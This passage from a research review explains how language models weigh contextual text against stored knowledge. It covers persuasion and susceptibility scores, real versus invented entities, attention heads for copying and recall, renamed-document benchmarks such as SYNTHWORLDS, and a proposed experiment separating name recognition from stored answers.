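The term p(answer | question) is also an average over the contexts. Both scores are zero if the context makes no difference.

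Suppose there are only two contexts, equally likely, which give a country's capital as Warsaw or London, and only these two possible answers.

| Country | Probability of "London" after the Warsaw context | After the London context | Persuasion of the London context | Susceptibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 10% | 30% | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| A made-up country | 10% | 90% | 0.37 | 0.37 |

For Poland, the average probability of "London" is 20%, so the persuasion score of the London context is 0.3 × log(0.3 / 0.2) + 0.7 × log(0.7 / 0.8), or about 0.03 with natural logarithms. The model's answer depends much more on the text when the country is made up.

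A low susceptibility score means that the answer is stable, but it may still be wrong. A model that ignored the text and always made the same guess would score zero. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) describes a later variant of the score that measures changes in the meaning of the answers instead of their exact wording.

### Real and invented entities

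Du and colleagues expected context to sway models less when the entity was familiar. They tested this with 122 kinds of fact, such as a country's official language. For each kind, they used 50 real entities, such as the singer Adele, and 50 invented ones, such as "Udo König", excluding invented names that occurred in the training data. They also wrote 600 short contexts for each kind, some stating an answer plainly, some emphasising it with a word such as "definitely", and some denying it.

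In Pythia 6.9B, real entities were significantly less susceptible than invented ones for 73 of the 122 kinds of fact when the questions were open, and for 61 when they were yes-or-no. The difference generally grew with model size. The smallest model, with 70 million parameters, showed no significant difference, perhaps because it had stored too little about the real entities.

Each entity appeared in only six of the 600 contexts used to calculate its susceptibility score, so about 99% of them were about something else. A high score for an invented country may therefore mean that the model copied an answer from a sentence about another country. The comparison shows that models' answers about real entities change less than their answers about invented ones, but it is weaker evidence about how models respond to a direct contradiction.

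It also doesn't separate the effect of recognizing an entity from the effect of having stored facts about it, because the real entities differ from the invented ones in both. Du and colleagues found a correlation of −0.23 between susceptibility and training frequency in Pythia 6.9B. They measured frequency by how often an entity occurred within 50 words of the correct answer, which is closer to how often the fact appeared in training than to how often the name did.

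### Copying and recall inside the model

To find out how models settle such conflicts, Yu and colleagues measured how much each attention head added to the scores of the true capital and the city in the prompt. They called heads that favoured the true capital "memory heads" and those that favoured the city in the prompt "in-context heads".

In Pythia 1.4B, multiplying the output of one memory head in layer 15 by −0.7 raised the share of answers that followed the text from 26% to 86% and cut the share that gave the true capital from 43% to 4%. Strengthening the same head had a smaller effect, raising the share of true capitals only to 50%.

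The intervention also removed the effect of the country's frequency. This suggests that frequency acts through the recall of facts, although so few answers still gave the true capital that any effect would have been hard to detect. The head's weights mostly promoted geographical words, and changing the head did not have the same effect on other kinds of fact. The head therefore seems to supply content about places rather than a general preference for memory or truth.

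Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, studied prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". For each model, they used 10,000 prompts about facts the model could complete correctly without the false statement. GPT-2 copied the false answer in 96% of cases. Attention contributed more to this outcome than the feedforward blocks, mostly in the later layers.

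The two heads in GPT-2 that did most to favour the true answer attended to "Google" and lowered its score, instead of raising the score of "Apple". When Ortu and colleagues multiplied these two heads' attention to the false answer by five, the share of true answers rose from 4% to 50%. A similar change to three heads in Pythia 6.9B raised the share from 30% to 50%.

Models also favored the stored answer more often when it was similar in meaning to the answer in the text, and this effect was stronger in larger models. Pythia 6.9B favored the stored answer in almost 45% of the most similar pairs. This matters for substitution because an obscure entity in a text may closely resemble a better-known one in the same field.

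*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reproduced most of these results but revised the explanation. The heads seem to suppress copying whether or not the copied word is true. When the researchers put the true answer in the prompt and multiplied the heads' attention by ten, both models gave that answer less than 70% of the time. If the heads suppressed only false statements, strengthening them would not have made the models less accurate when the prompt stated the truth.

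Some of the apparent recall was also copying. In 62% of the GPT-2 prompts, the correct answer was part of the subject's name, as in "Apple A5". With attention multiplied by ten, GPT-2 answered 71% of these prompts correctly but only 23% of the others. In Pythia 6.9B, strengthening the heads raised the share of correct answers from about 30% to about 40% when the name did not contain the answer, so this model did recall some facts.

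### Heads that change roles

If some attention heads always promoted the answer from memory and others always promoted the answer in the text, researchers could control which source a model used by removing one group. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) took this approach and found that pruning selected heads in later layers could shift a model towards either source.

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, showed that the same attention head can have opposite effects in different prompts. When a small Gemma model read a single false sentence about a capital, removing one head in layer 9 raised the probability of the text's answer by 0.13. When a longer, coherent passage supported the false claim, removing that head lowered the probability by 0.17. Two of the four most influential heads for the single sentence reversed their effect when the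 model read the longer passage.

Changes to several heads can also interfere with one another. With the longer passages, the stored answer had a probability of 0.03. Removing the most helpful head raised it to 0.12 and removing the top three to 0.24, but removing the top ten raised it to only 0.14. Li and colleagues think this happens because a change in an early layer alters what later heads receive.

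Their method, JuICE, selects heads whose effect is consistent across several kinds of conflict. It runs the model once to record those heads' outputs, then runs it again and adds scaled copies of them. Because the recordings come from an unmodified run, they should be less vulnerable to interference. The method could move models towards either memory or the text, and it almost completely reversed the tendency to follow even long false passages.

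These interventions show that models often still have the stored answer available when they copy a different one from the text, but not that recognising the name determines which answer they give. Campregher and colleagues found that the influence of some heads depended strongly on the type of answer, such as a location or a language. General familiarity with a name wouldn't explain that. Recognition could still affect the answer indirectly, since known-entity features in Gemma 2 make some recall heads attend more strongly to the name.

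### The same documents with new names

Another approach changes only the names in a set of documents and keeps the facts the same. *SYNTHWORLDS* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) provides two versions of a collection of more than 6,000 linked documents. One uses real names, and the other replaces them throughout, so Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent and Toronto becomes Metrovale. Related names stay consistent, so the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale.

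Gu and colleagues tested models on matching questions about each version. One question asks for the namesake of the city where Ryan Reynolds was born. Answering it requires finding that the city is Vancouver and then that its namesake is George Vancouver. The renamed question requires the same two steps. The advantage from stored knowledge is

knowledge advantage gap = performance with real names − performance with invented names.

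If a model correctly answered 70% of the questions with real names and 50% of those with invented names, the gap would be 20 percentage points. Without the documents, a model should answer almost none of the renamed questions, so nearly all its success with real names comes from memory. Models did better on both versions when given the documents, which sometimes narrowed the gap but did not close it.

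Models therefore make better use of documents about entities they know. In this test, the text and the model's memory agree, so the gap measures how much memory helps, not how much the model resists text that contradicts its memory. Renaming an entity removes the familiar name and also makes the stored facts unusable, so the gap can't show which of the two helped. *MemoReason* (2026) uses paired templates to examine how both familiarity and conflict affect models' reasoning from a text, but it does not try to identify the internal mechanism.

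### Recognition or a stored answer

Two explanations fit most of these results. A model might give less weight to a text because the name is familiar, or it might have stored an answer strongly enough to outweigh the text. Tests based on frequency or popularity can't easily distinguish these explanations.

Fouilhé and colleagues also tested whether the models could recall each fact without a conflicting statement in the prompt. The smaller Pythia models and GPT-2 recalled no correct authors for a set of 500 books, and they almost never gave the true author when the prompt named another. Without this check, the models would have seemed to strongly prefer the text. The result fits the stored-answer explanation, but the models may not have recognised the book titles either.

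The evidence therefore suggests that resistance comes mainly from stored answers, though the wording of the prompt also has a large effect. Researchers don't yet know whether recognition has an effect of its own. To find out, they would need to vary recognition and storage separately.

| | The model has stored the fact | The model has not stored the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar name | Resistance under either explanation | Resistance only if recognition matters |
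| Unfamiliar name | Resistance only if the stored answer matters | Little resistance under either explanation |

The most informative case is a familiar name about which the model has no stored answer. A model might recognise a famous singer but have no information about the singer's childhood dog. Researchers could write a passage that gives the dog an invented name, then make a second version about an invented singer. The memorisation ratio wouldn't work here, because the model would have no original answer to return to, but researchers could compare the probability the model gives to the dog's name in each version. If recognising the singer is enough to make the model resist the passage, that probability should be lower for the famous singer.

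Models often store facts they can't recall directly, so researchers would need to test each fact in several formats before using it, and repeat the conflict test with different wordings. Even then, the famous name could activate associations with other animals linked to the singer, which might interfere with the model's use of the passage. Steering an open model's recognition signal within its normal range would help rule this out.
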